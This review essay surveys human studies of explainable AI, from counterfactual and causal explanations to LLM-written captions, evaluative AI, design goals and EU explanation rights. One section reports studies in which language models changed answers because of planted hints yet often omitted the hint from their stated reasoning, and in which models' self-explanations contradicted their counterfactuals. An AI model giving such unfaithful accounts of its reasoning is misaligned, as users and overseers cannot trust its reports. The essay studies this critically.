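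The type of feature mattered more than the type of explanation. People improved between the training and the test on questions about gender and stomach-fullness, which have two values each, but not on questions about weight, units or drinking time. This happened in all three groups, so the explanations did not cause it. Advice to move a credit rating "from bad to good" may therefore be easier to learn from than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6, though the study didn't test that wording. In Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), two further experiments with 136 and 211 people fit the same overall pattern, in which counterfactuals improved understanding slightly more than causal explanations did and people preferred them.

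Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, removed the extra fact and compared counterfactual explanations ("if she had drunk fewer units") with causal ones ("because she drank many units"). Participants rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations, then judged 16 new cases without explanations. Half used SafeLimit. The others used ChemSafe, an invented app with the same underlying cases, which used features unfamiliar to most people to judge whether chemicals were safe to handle. In two of the four experiments, participants predicted the app's verdict. In the other two, they imagined that the case was their own and decided whether they would drive, or handle the chemical. Accuracy here means agreement with the app.

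| Experiment | People | App's verdicts | Task | Helpfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | Correct | Predict the app | Counterfactuals higher (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.71) |
| 2 | 173 | Correct | Decide for oneself | No significant difference (p = 0.068) | Counterfactuals higher (p about 0.03) |
| 3a | 184 | All wrong | Predict the app | No significant difference (p = 0.89) | No significant difference (p = 0.69) |
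| 3b | 186 | All wrong | Decide for oneself | No significant difference (p = 0.06) | No significant difference (p = 0.36) |

Experiment 1 again shows a gap between liking and understanding. Celar and Byrne suggest that Experiment 2 partly explains this gap, because people use counterfactuals to plan their own behaviour and so benefit from them when making their own decisions. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. Nobody tested the difference between the two experiments directly, and the advantage in Experiment 2 was uneven, with counterfactuals leading to clearly better decisions on eight of the 16 cases and clearly worse ones on six.

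Counterfactuals helped more when the real outcome was good, and causal explanations helped more when it was bad. Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn most from explanations that mention a bad outcome, whether it is what would have happened if a driver had not eaten or what did happen because he had not. If the pattern held for loans, a refused applicant might learn more from a causal explanation, such as "because your debts are high", than from the counterfactual that most researchers would offer. None of the experiments described here tested this with loans.

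When the app was always wrong, people noticed in the familiar setting of drink-driving. They rated the explanations for drink-driving verdicts as less helpful than those for chemicals, and their predictions agreed with the app only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for chemicals. They were still more confident about drink-driving, presumably because they trusted their own knowledge. In an unfamiliar field, they had little knowledge to check a false explanation against, whether it was counterfactual or causal.

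Explanations can also improve understanding without making people like them more. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions of an AI's decisions but did not reliably make them feel more confident. The same paper cites a finding that satisfaction depended heavily on whether an explanation seemed fair and whether people felt able to act on it. Neither quality has much to do with how the model works, so a satisfaction score may partly measure how people feel about the decision itself.

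### Explanations that cite aims and reasons

A loan officer who turned down an applicant might say that she wanted to avoid a bad debt. This is a reason explanation because it gives what she saw as favouring the decision. A teleological explanation is broader and cites any purpose, goal or function, as in "the car stopped to let the pedestrians cross".

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues that the outputs of XAI methods should not count as a model's reasons. He considers two families of theory about what reasons are. The first holds that reasons are mental states that cause an action or dispose someone towards it. Graff finds it unclear how the internal states of a black box could amount to treating something as a reason in favour. The second holds that giving a reason means showing the decision in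 a good light from the decision-maker's own perspective. This makes sense only if the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs that we can recognise, and Graff argues that black-box models don't meet this condition. He concludes that causal explanations fit XAI better, and that describing XAI outputs as reasons may lead users to expect too much of a system and rely on it too heavily.

The best reply starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do by crediting it with goals and beliefs. Knowing a goal can help us predict behaviour that a list of immediate causes would miss. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if their usual one is closed, and so will a self-driving car that plans its route. Such a car may also compare the likely results of stopping and of driving on, in which case "it stopped to avoid hitting the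 pedestrians" is a human way of talking about the car that also describes a step in its program.

For systems that plan, this reply is a convincing defence of citing their goals. It doesn't fully answer Graff, because calculating that one result has a higher value is not obviously the same as caring about it. It also doesn't apply to the loan formula, which has no goal and no alternatives to compare. An applicant who wants a reason would need to ask the lender's staff to justify their decision to use a formula that penalises debt.

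People seem to like explanations that cite aims. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked them to explain what a blue car did. The researchers told half of them that it was a self-driving car and described it to the rest simply as a car. Each person wrote a plain description and three explanations, covering why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would make it act differently. Another 382 people then each rated 13 of the explanations, but not the plain descriptions.

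Explanations written in answer to the question about goals got significantly higher ratings than counterfactual ones. The more an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions, the better people thought it was and the more they trusted it. This impression predicted their ratings better than anything else the researchers measured. Participants referred to the mental states of self-driving cars as readily as to those of human drivers.

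These ratings don't settle the dispute with Graff. People might prefer explanations that cite aims because they credit the car with more understanding than it has, which is the danger he warns about. The study also measured how good the explanations seemed, not whether they helped anyone predict what the car would do next.

The comparison also put counterfactuals at a disadvantage. The instructions asked for changes to the scene and said that the car's new actions need not be good. Some writers struggled to think of any change. Writers produced sentences like "if the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped", which name a cause but not the purpose of stopping. Gyevnar and colleagues observe that a counterfactual can also express a purpose if it changes the action instead of the cause, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians".

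## Explanations in words, dialogue and argument

Every type of explanation described so far can be written as a sentence without changing its content. Longer text can do more, because its writer has to choose which facts to mention and how to connect them, and because the reader may be able to reply.

### What words add

The lender might tell the applicant, "You earn less than the average applicant and owe more, and a recent missed payment made us more cautious." This is easier to understand than a chart with four bars, partly because it leaves out the applicant's short time in the job. It also turns the remaining facts into a story, and a writer who wants the story to flow could add false or unsupported details without noticing. Here, "recent" is unsupported because the lender's file doesn't date the missed payment, and "made us more cautious" is wrong because the result came from a weighted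 sum.

Text can also set out the arguments for and against a decision. The case for approving the loan might include the applicant's income and three years in the job, which add 2.0 and 0.3 points to the score when measured from zero. If they are measured from the average applicant instead, both lower the score, and nothing in the file supports approval. Whoever writes the argument therefore has to choose a baseline before deciding which facts support approval and which count against it.

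Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, have made such text easy to produce. The table separates three uses that are often confused.

| Use | What the text describes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Describing another method's output | A chart or a list of numbers | The chart may misrepresent the model, or the text may misrepresent the chart. |
| Answering a user's questions about a model | Whatever the user asks about | The system may misread the question, or the user may not know what to ask. |
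| Justifying the language model's own answer | Reasons that support the answer | Those reasons may have played no part in producing it. |

### Describing a chart

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether generated text helps people looking at an XAI chart. They took seven charts from published work, including a LIME chart, two kinds of SHAP plot and a heatmap of a circuit board. They gave each image to a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with facts about the task and the underlying model. They told it to cover six points, including how to read the chart, what it showed in this case and what that implied in practice.

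The 128 participants saw all seven charts both with and without the text, in either order. Each time, they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction. With the text, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and perceived trust by 0.26, from 3.76 to 4.01 (both p < 0.001). Perceived understanding rose for every chart, with gains ranging from 0.19 points for highlighted words in a biography to 0.53 for the circuit board. People who rarely used XAI tools gained more. An earlier run with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, gave similar gains of 0.43 in understanding and 0.30 in trust.

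These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and the study did not test what they had learned. Nearly all the gain in trust went together with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either real comprehension or an illusion created by logical-sounding text. They also instructed the language model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, so the text for the circuit board reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. That is a reason to trust the system even for someone who can't read the heatmap. No group saw a caption written by a person, so the benefit may come from having any caption at all. The sample was also unusual, since 59 per cent of participants said they used XAI tools at least weekly.

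There is some evidence that stories improve actual understanding. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by David Martens and colleagues that turned SHAP values into short narratives. Readers' measured understanding of the model's reasoning tended to be much better than with raw SHAP output, but they agreed with the AI's decisions just as often.

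### Letting the user choose the question

A fixed caption answers the question its writer anticipated, but in a dialogue the applicant can ask other questions, such as what would happen if they paid off the car loan. The system should then run the formula with a debt ratio of 13 and report a score of 0.02, just enough for approval. Answering "Why did my colleague get a loan?" requires the colleague's file, and "Would a better-paid job help?" may be about the formula or about the applicant's life. If a language model answered these three questions from general knowledge of lending, its answers could be plausible but wrong for this lender.

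TalkToModel, one of the best-known systems of this kind, responds to users' questions by working on the underlying model and its data. According to Truss and colleagues, such systems have improved people's performance on objective tasks but rely on users knowing which questions to ask. This is a serious limitation because the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed rarely noticed what an explanation had left out.

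Including an explanation in an answer may also discourage further questions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed people a chatbot's answers to factual questions and invited them to write a follow-up question. When the answer was right, 71.4 per cent wrote one if the answer had no explanation, and 28.2 per cent if it had one. When the answer was wrong, the figures were similar, at 65.3 and 27.6 per cent. The explanations satisfied people's curiosity even when the answer was wrong.

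### A model's account of its own answer

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers. Kim and colleagues point out that these reasons describe why the answer is correct, which isn't necessarily why the model produced it. Users often miss the difference. Of 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT, nine believed its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answer. Three others, who all knew language models well, firmly disagreed, and one of them said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

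Researchers can test such accounts by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the professor. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) applied this method to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

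A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The keyword search can't establish this, because a model can mention a hint without stating that it relied on it, and a short answer has less room to mention it. The lower figure matters more for users who read only the final answer.

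*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out, so an omission doesn't by itself make an explanation false. But if the model would have chosen C without the professor's opinion, someone who asks why it chose B rather than C needs to know about that opinion.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing measures of faithfulness don't suit language models. A model can answer the same question differently on two runs, a small change in wording can alter its output, and asking for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the hint caused the change, and researchers need to repeat each test.

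Counterfactuals are easier to check, since researchers can make the change a model suggests and run the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) did this and found that larger models were better at proposing edits that changed their own decisions. Prompts that guided the model with a rationale produced smaller edits that agreed better with human reasons but were less faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about this gap between plausibility and faithfulness.

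A model's explanations of its own decisions can also conflict with each other. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined models that decide whether two database records refer to the same thing. The features the models named as important only partly matched the ones changed in their counterfactuals. Post-hoc methods were substantially more reliable but took much more computing. The paper's own method, Ellmer, uses the model's self-explanation to guide a post-hoc search, which preserves the quality of the explanations with less computing. Self-explanations therefore seem best used as starting points that still need checking.

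Researchers can also try to translate a model's internal activity into text instead of relying on the explanation the model generates. These tools are for experts who oversee models and would be of little use to a loan applicant.

### Sources, contradictions and persuasion

A justification changes how people treat an answer, whether or not it is faithful. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from "Theta", an invented language model that was right half the time. Some of Theta's responses included an explanation, some included three links to sources, and some included both. The table gives the percentage of people's final answers that were correct. The last column is the average of the other two.

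| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 |
| With both | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Sources helped whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources alone gave the best results on average, but that depends on Theta's poor accuracy. If people behaved the same way with a better model, sources with an explanation would do better than sources alone once the model was right more than about 57 per cent of the time.

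Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who had clicked gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but ignored them. This may be because more careful people click more. The links were also real and mostly accurate, whereas a chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented pages could do harm. People seem readier to check sources in other settings. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 64 per cent of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim they assessed, and only three of 208 opened neither. Participants also found this evidence useful more often than anything else they saw, including the AI's explanations.

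People agreed with Theta's wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 per cent) than when it was consistent (83.3 per cent). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. The contradictions seem to have warned people, but the researchers had not planted them, so something else about those three questions may have contributed.

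Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o predict whether people's incomes were above a threshold or whether students would pass a course, and explain each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants made 20 decisions each, with feedback, and a quarter of them saw predictions without explanations.

The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.44). They made people follow the AI more often, but the clearest increase came from the neutral text (p = 0.03 compared with predictions alone). The increase for persuasive text was not significant, and the effect weakened for extremely persuasive text. The researchers had instead expected reliance to increase with persuasiveness. The extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off.

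In an unplanned analysis, much of the increase in following the AI came on wrong predictions, which may explain why following it more often didn't help. So in both experiments, an ordinary, fluent justification was enough to make people accept more errors, without any attempt to manipulate them.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argued that the recommendation itself is the problem. He imagined two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argued that explainable AI usually works like Bluster. Even a contrastive explanation justifies the machine's choice over the alternatives, so it gives little help to somebody who suspects that one of the alternatives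 is right.

His replacement, which he called evaluative AI, would work like Prudence. For a doctor examining a skin lesion, the system might narrow seven possible diagnoses to three without choosing among them. If the doctor then chooses to explore basal cell carcinoma, the system lists the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. Miller based this on research showing that experts tend to decide by forming a few hypotheses intuitively and then testing them. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who quickly formed a hypothesis and looked for evidence against it did best.

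Miller intended the method for important, infrequent decisions by people who are accountable for the result and have time to think. It could suit a loan officer reviewing an appeal, but not a lender that handles thousands of applications a day. He also conceded that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several hypotheses is unlikely to take less effort than reading one recommendation.

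#### Measuring evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Here h is a hypothesis, such as "this borrower will default", and x is the value of one feature. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it.

Suppose 30 per cent of past borrowers who defaulted had missed one payment, compared with 10 per cent of those who repaid. The weight of a missed payment is then log 3, or 1.10 with natural logarithms. If 20 per cent of the defaulters and 25 per cent of the others had spent three years in their jobs, the weight of that job history is log 0.8, or −0.22. If the two features are independent within each group, the weights add up to 0.88, which favours default. But if one borrower in ten defaults, this evidence raises the probability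 of default from 10 per cent to just 21 per cent. A loan officer who saw the weights without the initial 10 per cent could easily misjudge the case.

#### Three tests

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three price categories without a prediction. The model was wrong about half of the houses. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and the true outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better.

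| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with wrong predictions (per cent) | 73.9 | 54.2 | 53.3 |
| Disagreed with right predictions (per cent) | 17.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |

People who saw evidence for all three prices gave significantly better estimates than either of the other groups and took no longer. Compared with the group that saw predictions, their rate of following wrong predictions was about 21 percentage points lower, but their rate of rejecting right ones was about seven points higher. This is a net benefit when the model is wrong half the time. If these rates held for a better model, the benefit would disappear once the model was right in about three-quarters of cases, or sooner, since people who reject a wrong price don't always choose the right one.

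The evidence could also mislead people. In a follow-up study, everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose "medium" for one house because all the evidence supported that choice, but the house's price was high. When a model is wrong about a case, its evidence can influence people as strongly as a recommendation would.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from evaluative AI. His 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four people had an above-median income. The evidence consisted of SHAP contributions, described in words and sorted into points for and against. The group that could open this evidence on request had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without any help and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. The differences between groups were not significant (p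 = 0.154). Only 63 per cent of the on-request group opened the evidence in every round, as Miller had feared. The task was also a narrow test of Miller's idea, because with two possible outcomes, evidence for one is evidence against the other.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that accuracy might hide. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present among 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. To measure how much evidence people required before answering yes, they used the criterion from signal detection theory:

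c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

H is the share of present themes that a person detects, and F is the share of absent themes that the person reports. Z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A higher criterion means more caution. Someone who detects half of the present themes and reports 2.5 per cent of the absent ones has a criterion of about 0.98.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Benk and Miller call the lower criterion a hidden bias. However, the baseline was 1.16, so people who saw recommendations were still cautious. Less caution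 is also an improvement wherever a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. The concern is justified in Benk and Miller's example of a forensic analyst identifying a suspect.

Miller co-wrote both studies that favour his proposal. All three studies tested members of the public, although he designed the method for experts. Related studies with clinicians have been small. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) showed three kinds of argument to eight physicians, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compared information alone with information plus recommendations among 35 participants working through medical emergencies.

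## What explanations are for, and for whom

Miller designed evaluative AI for experts with time to think, and a method that suits them may not help a refused loan applicant. A design goal is what designers want an explanation to achieve for a particular group of users. Mangold and colleagues apply the term to the whole system, because an explanation can help people use a system but can't do their task for them. They derive design goals partly from the task and partly from more general demands, such as users' emotional needs and ethical standards.

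### Three groups of users and eight goals

Mohseni and colleagues sorted users by their knowledge of machine learning. AI novices use AI products in daily life but know little or nothing about machine learning. Data experts use machine learning for analysis, decisions or research, but generally don't know the technical details of the algorithms. This group includes data scientists and specialists in other fields, such as medicine and cybersecurity. AI experts design the models and the methods for explaining them. The table lists the eight goals that Mohseni and colleagues matched to these groups, with examples from the loan case.

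| Group | Goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI novices | Algorithmic transparency | Applicants understand how the lender arrives at a score. |
| AI novices | Trust and reliance | People judge how reliable the score is and use it accordingly. |
| AI novices | Bias mitigation | Applicants check whether the lender treats people like them unfairly. |
| AI novices | Privacy awareness | Applicants see which of their personal data the lender uses. |
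| Data experts | Model visualisation and inspection | Analysts find the kinds of applicant for whom the score is often wrong. |
| Data experts | Model tuning and selection | Analysts compare several models and adjust one to the lender's customers. |
| AI experts | Model interpretability | Engineers learn what patterns a neural network has found in past loans. |
| AI experts | Model debugging | Engineers trace a fault to the model's structure or training and fix it. |

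Transparency, inspection and interpretability are nearly the same goal. Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but kept the goals separate because different research fields pursue them with different methods: human-computer interaction for novices, visual analytics for data experts and machine learning for AI experts. They also describe the three groups as mainly an organisational convenience.

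Their list comes from 226 papers, mostly in computer science. They used the first 40 to decide what to record about each paper, then searched more widely. Near the end they added another 80, partly to balance the number in each category. The number of papers behind a goal is therefore a poor measure of how much attention researchers pay to it, and a worse one of how much users care about it.

### Five later additions

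Mangold and colleagues added three goals for AI novices and two for data experts.

- **Responsible use** (novices): people understand what the system can do, where it fails and what risks come with using it.
- **Acceptance** (novices): people see how the system fits their own aims, and intend to use it.
- **User experience** (novices): people can find their way around the system, including its complex functions. One system, for example, explained in words how to read and use its chart of similarity scores.
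- **Human-AI collaboration** (data experts): the person and the system learn from each other, each does what it does best, and the person stays in charge.
- **System and user task performance** (data experts): people learn the most effective ways to use the system and avoid common mistakes.

These goals come from the 65 user studies they reviewed, which they found in two computing databases. One of the researchers reread each study's research questions, turned them into goals and assigned each goal to the group the study was aimed at. Fifty-six studies tested only AI novices, four tested only data experts and five tested both, so the two goals for data experts come from nine studies at most. No study tested AI experts. The search returned only papers containing "trust", "engagement" or "cognitive load", which probably favoured some goals over others.

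Mangold and colleagues warn that their list reflects what developers chose to study and may not match what users need. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked 179 students on online degree courses to rate how important 12 aspects of AI recommender systems were to them, on a scale from 1 to 5. An explanation of the criteria behind a result had the highest median rating, 5, while explanations of how the algorithm works and which data it uses each had a median of 4. The students cared least about whether the result agreed with their view of themselves (median 3). Individual opinions varied widely, though. The students also didn't have to choose between the aspects, so their ratings give designers little help when two goals conflict.

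### From a goal to a measure

Mangold and colleagues recommend six steps for putting design goals into practice:

1. Identify the user group, ideally after finding out what users need and before building the system.
2. Select the design goals for that group.
3. Build in features that serve those goals, such as information about the system's limits to encourage responsible use.
4. Turn the goals into research questions.
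5. Choose measures that answer the questions, such as intention to use for the goal of acceptance.
6. Run the study and check whether the system met its goals.

They concede that real development is less orderly. The procedure does guard against using the same measure for several different goals, a fault that Mohseni and colleagues found common. It is weaker on choosing the goals. Mangold and colleagues advise designers to pursue as many goals as they can and to narrow the list for practical reasons, such as technical feasibility, but they don't discuss what to do when achieving one goal makes another harder to reach.

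### Three people and one refusal

At least three people might want an explanation of the refused loan.

| Person | Goal | Question | Explanation | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Contest the refusal or qualify later | Is my file right, and what would change the result? | The values the lender used, and counterfactuals | Whether the applicant spots an error or picks a change that works |
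| Loan officer | Follow good scores and overrule bad ones | Should I accept this score? | Evidence for and against, with past repayment rates | Correct decisions, counted separately for right and wrong scores |
| Auditor | Find unlawful discrimination | Does the lender treat one group worse? | The whole formula, and results for each group | Share of deliberately planted faults that the auditor finds |

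Suppose a clerk typed 3 instead of 23 for the applicant's years in the job. With the correct figure, the score would be 0.7 and the lender would approve the loan. The counterfactual about an income of 66 is still true of the formula, but an applicant who relied on it would look for better-paid work instead of asking the lender to correct the error. A list of the values in the file would let the applicant see the mistake. For an applicant whose file is correct, the same list is much less useful than the counterfactual.

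The loan officer may know something that the file leaves out, for instance that the missed payment was the bank's fault. Removing the missed payment raises the score only to −0.8, so the officer learns that this alone doesn't change the result. The officer also needs to know how often people with similar scores have repaid their loans, which neither the list of values nor the counterfactual shows.

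The auditor can't detect discrimination from one refusal, and even the full formula may not reveal it, because the formula doesn't include gender. Suppose the women who apply have spent three fewer years in their jobs than the men, on average, because more of them have taken time off to raise children. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the women's scores will be 0.3 points lower on average. To discover this, the auditor needs data about many applicants as well as the formula.

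Three short explanations would serve all three people better than a single document containing everything. With a single document, the applicant would have to find one wrong number among weights, repayment rates and group averages, and the lender would have to keep other people's financial details out of it.

### Goals that conflict

Acceptance can conflict with appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A lender that wants staff to use a new scoring system could make it more attractive by saying little about its failures. But responsible use, another of Mangold and colleagues' goals for the same group, requires people to know about those failures.

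Mohseni and colleagues' goal of trust and reliance contains the same conflict. They write that explanations can improve users' trust and that they let users adjust their view of the system's accuracy. An explanation can do both only when people trust the system less than it deserves.

An explanation might lead a loan officer to follow a model's recommendations 90% of the time instead of 80%, whether the model is right or wrong. If the model is right about 80 of 100 applications, the officer's correct decisions rise from 68 to 74. If it is right about only 40, they fall from 44 to 42. Even with the better model, the officer accepts two mistakes they would previously have caught, each of which is a bad loan or a person wrongly refused. Raising trust is a defensible goal when people underrate a good system, but it is a poor substitute for helping them recognise the cases the system gets wrong,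 where more trust only does harm.

Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to the system's quality. Mohseni and colleagues describe an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even when the reason conveyed no information. They also cite a study by Nourani and colleagues in which people's impression of a system's accuracy depended on whether its explanations made sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A designer who aims only for higher trust could therefore succeed with an uninformative explanation.

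Some researchers count persuasiveness as a quality of a good explanation. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people rate explanations from a system that detects fake product reviews. They compared text written by a language model with a version that highlighted influential words, and found advantages for the text in perceived trust, persuasiveness and understandability. They also warn that free-form text can over-persuade people without giving them much understanding. Persuasiveness helps users only when the system is right about the review, and a persuasiveness rating doesn't measure whether it is. Their method usefully includes a separate step in which designers state the goals of an explanation before writing it, which at least makes any intention to persuade explicit.

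Transparency conflicts with the need to avoid overloading people. Mohseni and colleagues faced this conflict in their own project, where eight university researchers worked for a year on a system to help ordinary readers spot fake news. Readers reacted badly to highlighted keywords that had little influence on the result, so the team filtered out the weakest ones. In the loan example, years in the job has the shortest bar on a chart that compares the applicant with the average. A similar filter might remove that bar, including the number that the clerk mistyped.

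Findings are mixed on how much an explanation should include. Mohseni and colleagues cite a study which found that explanations of everyday recommendations, such as those on Amazon and YouTube, can take more effort than they are worth. But in a study of a music recommender, the completeness of an explanation improved people's understanding more than its soundness did. The right amount of detail probably depends on how much harm an omission could do. Someone choosing a film loses little if the explanation leaves out a minor factor, but someone whose application was refused should at least be able to ask for every value in the file.

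### Whether AI expertise is the right way to sort people

Two schemes for classifying users can give a loan officer with 20 years' experience and no training in machine learning different goals, neither of which describes the job very well. Mohseni and colleagues would call the officer a data expert, because their data experts include specialists who use machine learning to make decisions. The officer's goals would then be inspecting and tuning models. Mangold and colleagues could call the officer an AI novice, since they allow novices to be experts in their own field, and the goals would then be trust and acceptance.

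Classifying users by their knowledge of AI puts a doctor and a patient in the same group, and this problem affects much of the evidence. Of the 65 studies, 31 included domain experts, such as doctors and biologists, but only nine included data experts. At least 22 studies must therefore have tested domain experts who counted as AI novices.

Knowledge of the subject affects what people gain from an explanation. Mohseni and colleagues cite a study of expert translators, who preferred a system with explanations only when the explanations told them something they didn't readily know. In Celar and Byrne's experiments, people noticed an app's mistakes about drink-driving more readily than its mistakes about unfamiliar chemicals. Knowledge of AI also matters. Captions for XAI charts helped most when people rarely used such tools.

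A person's role may matter more than either kind of knowledge. An accountant who is refused a loan might understand credit as well as the loan officer does, but can't overrule the score. It seems better to choose an explanation's goal based on what the person can do about the output, then use both kinds of knowledge to decide how much to explain and in what terms. Mangold and colleagues allow for this by presenting their categories as a guide that designers should adapt to each case.

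### Contesting a decision

Neither list of goals includes contesting a decision, though a refused applicant may want this most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, provides a legal basis for this goal. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their view and to contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

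The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided what that information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more.

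The court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

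That last option closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, so the lender's letter about an income of 66 might meet much of the requirement. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't match the model. A counterfactual still wouldn't reveal the clerk's typing error. To find it, the applicant can use a separate part of Article 15, which gives people access to their personal data so that they can check it.

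Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets or other people's privacy. They have to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. This affects explanations by example, such as the list an expert proposed giving the woman in the Austrian case. It would have shown scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation she received. Such a list could help her contest the decision, but it could also reveal other people's data.

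The GDPR right is less certain when a human takes part in the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A lender that routinely follows the scores it buys would probably be covered, but one whose staff weigh the score against other facts might not be.

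Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect, because it covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It gives those affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only certain systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

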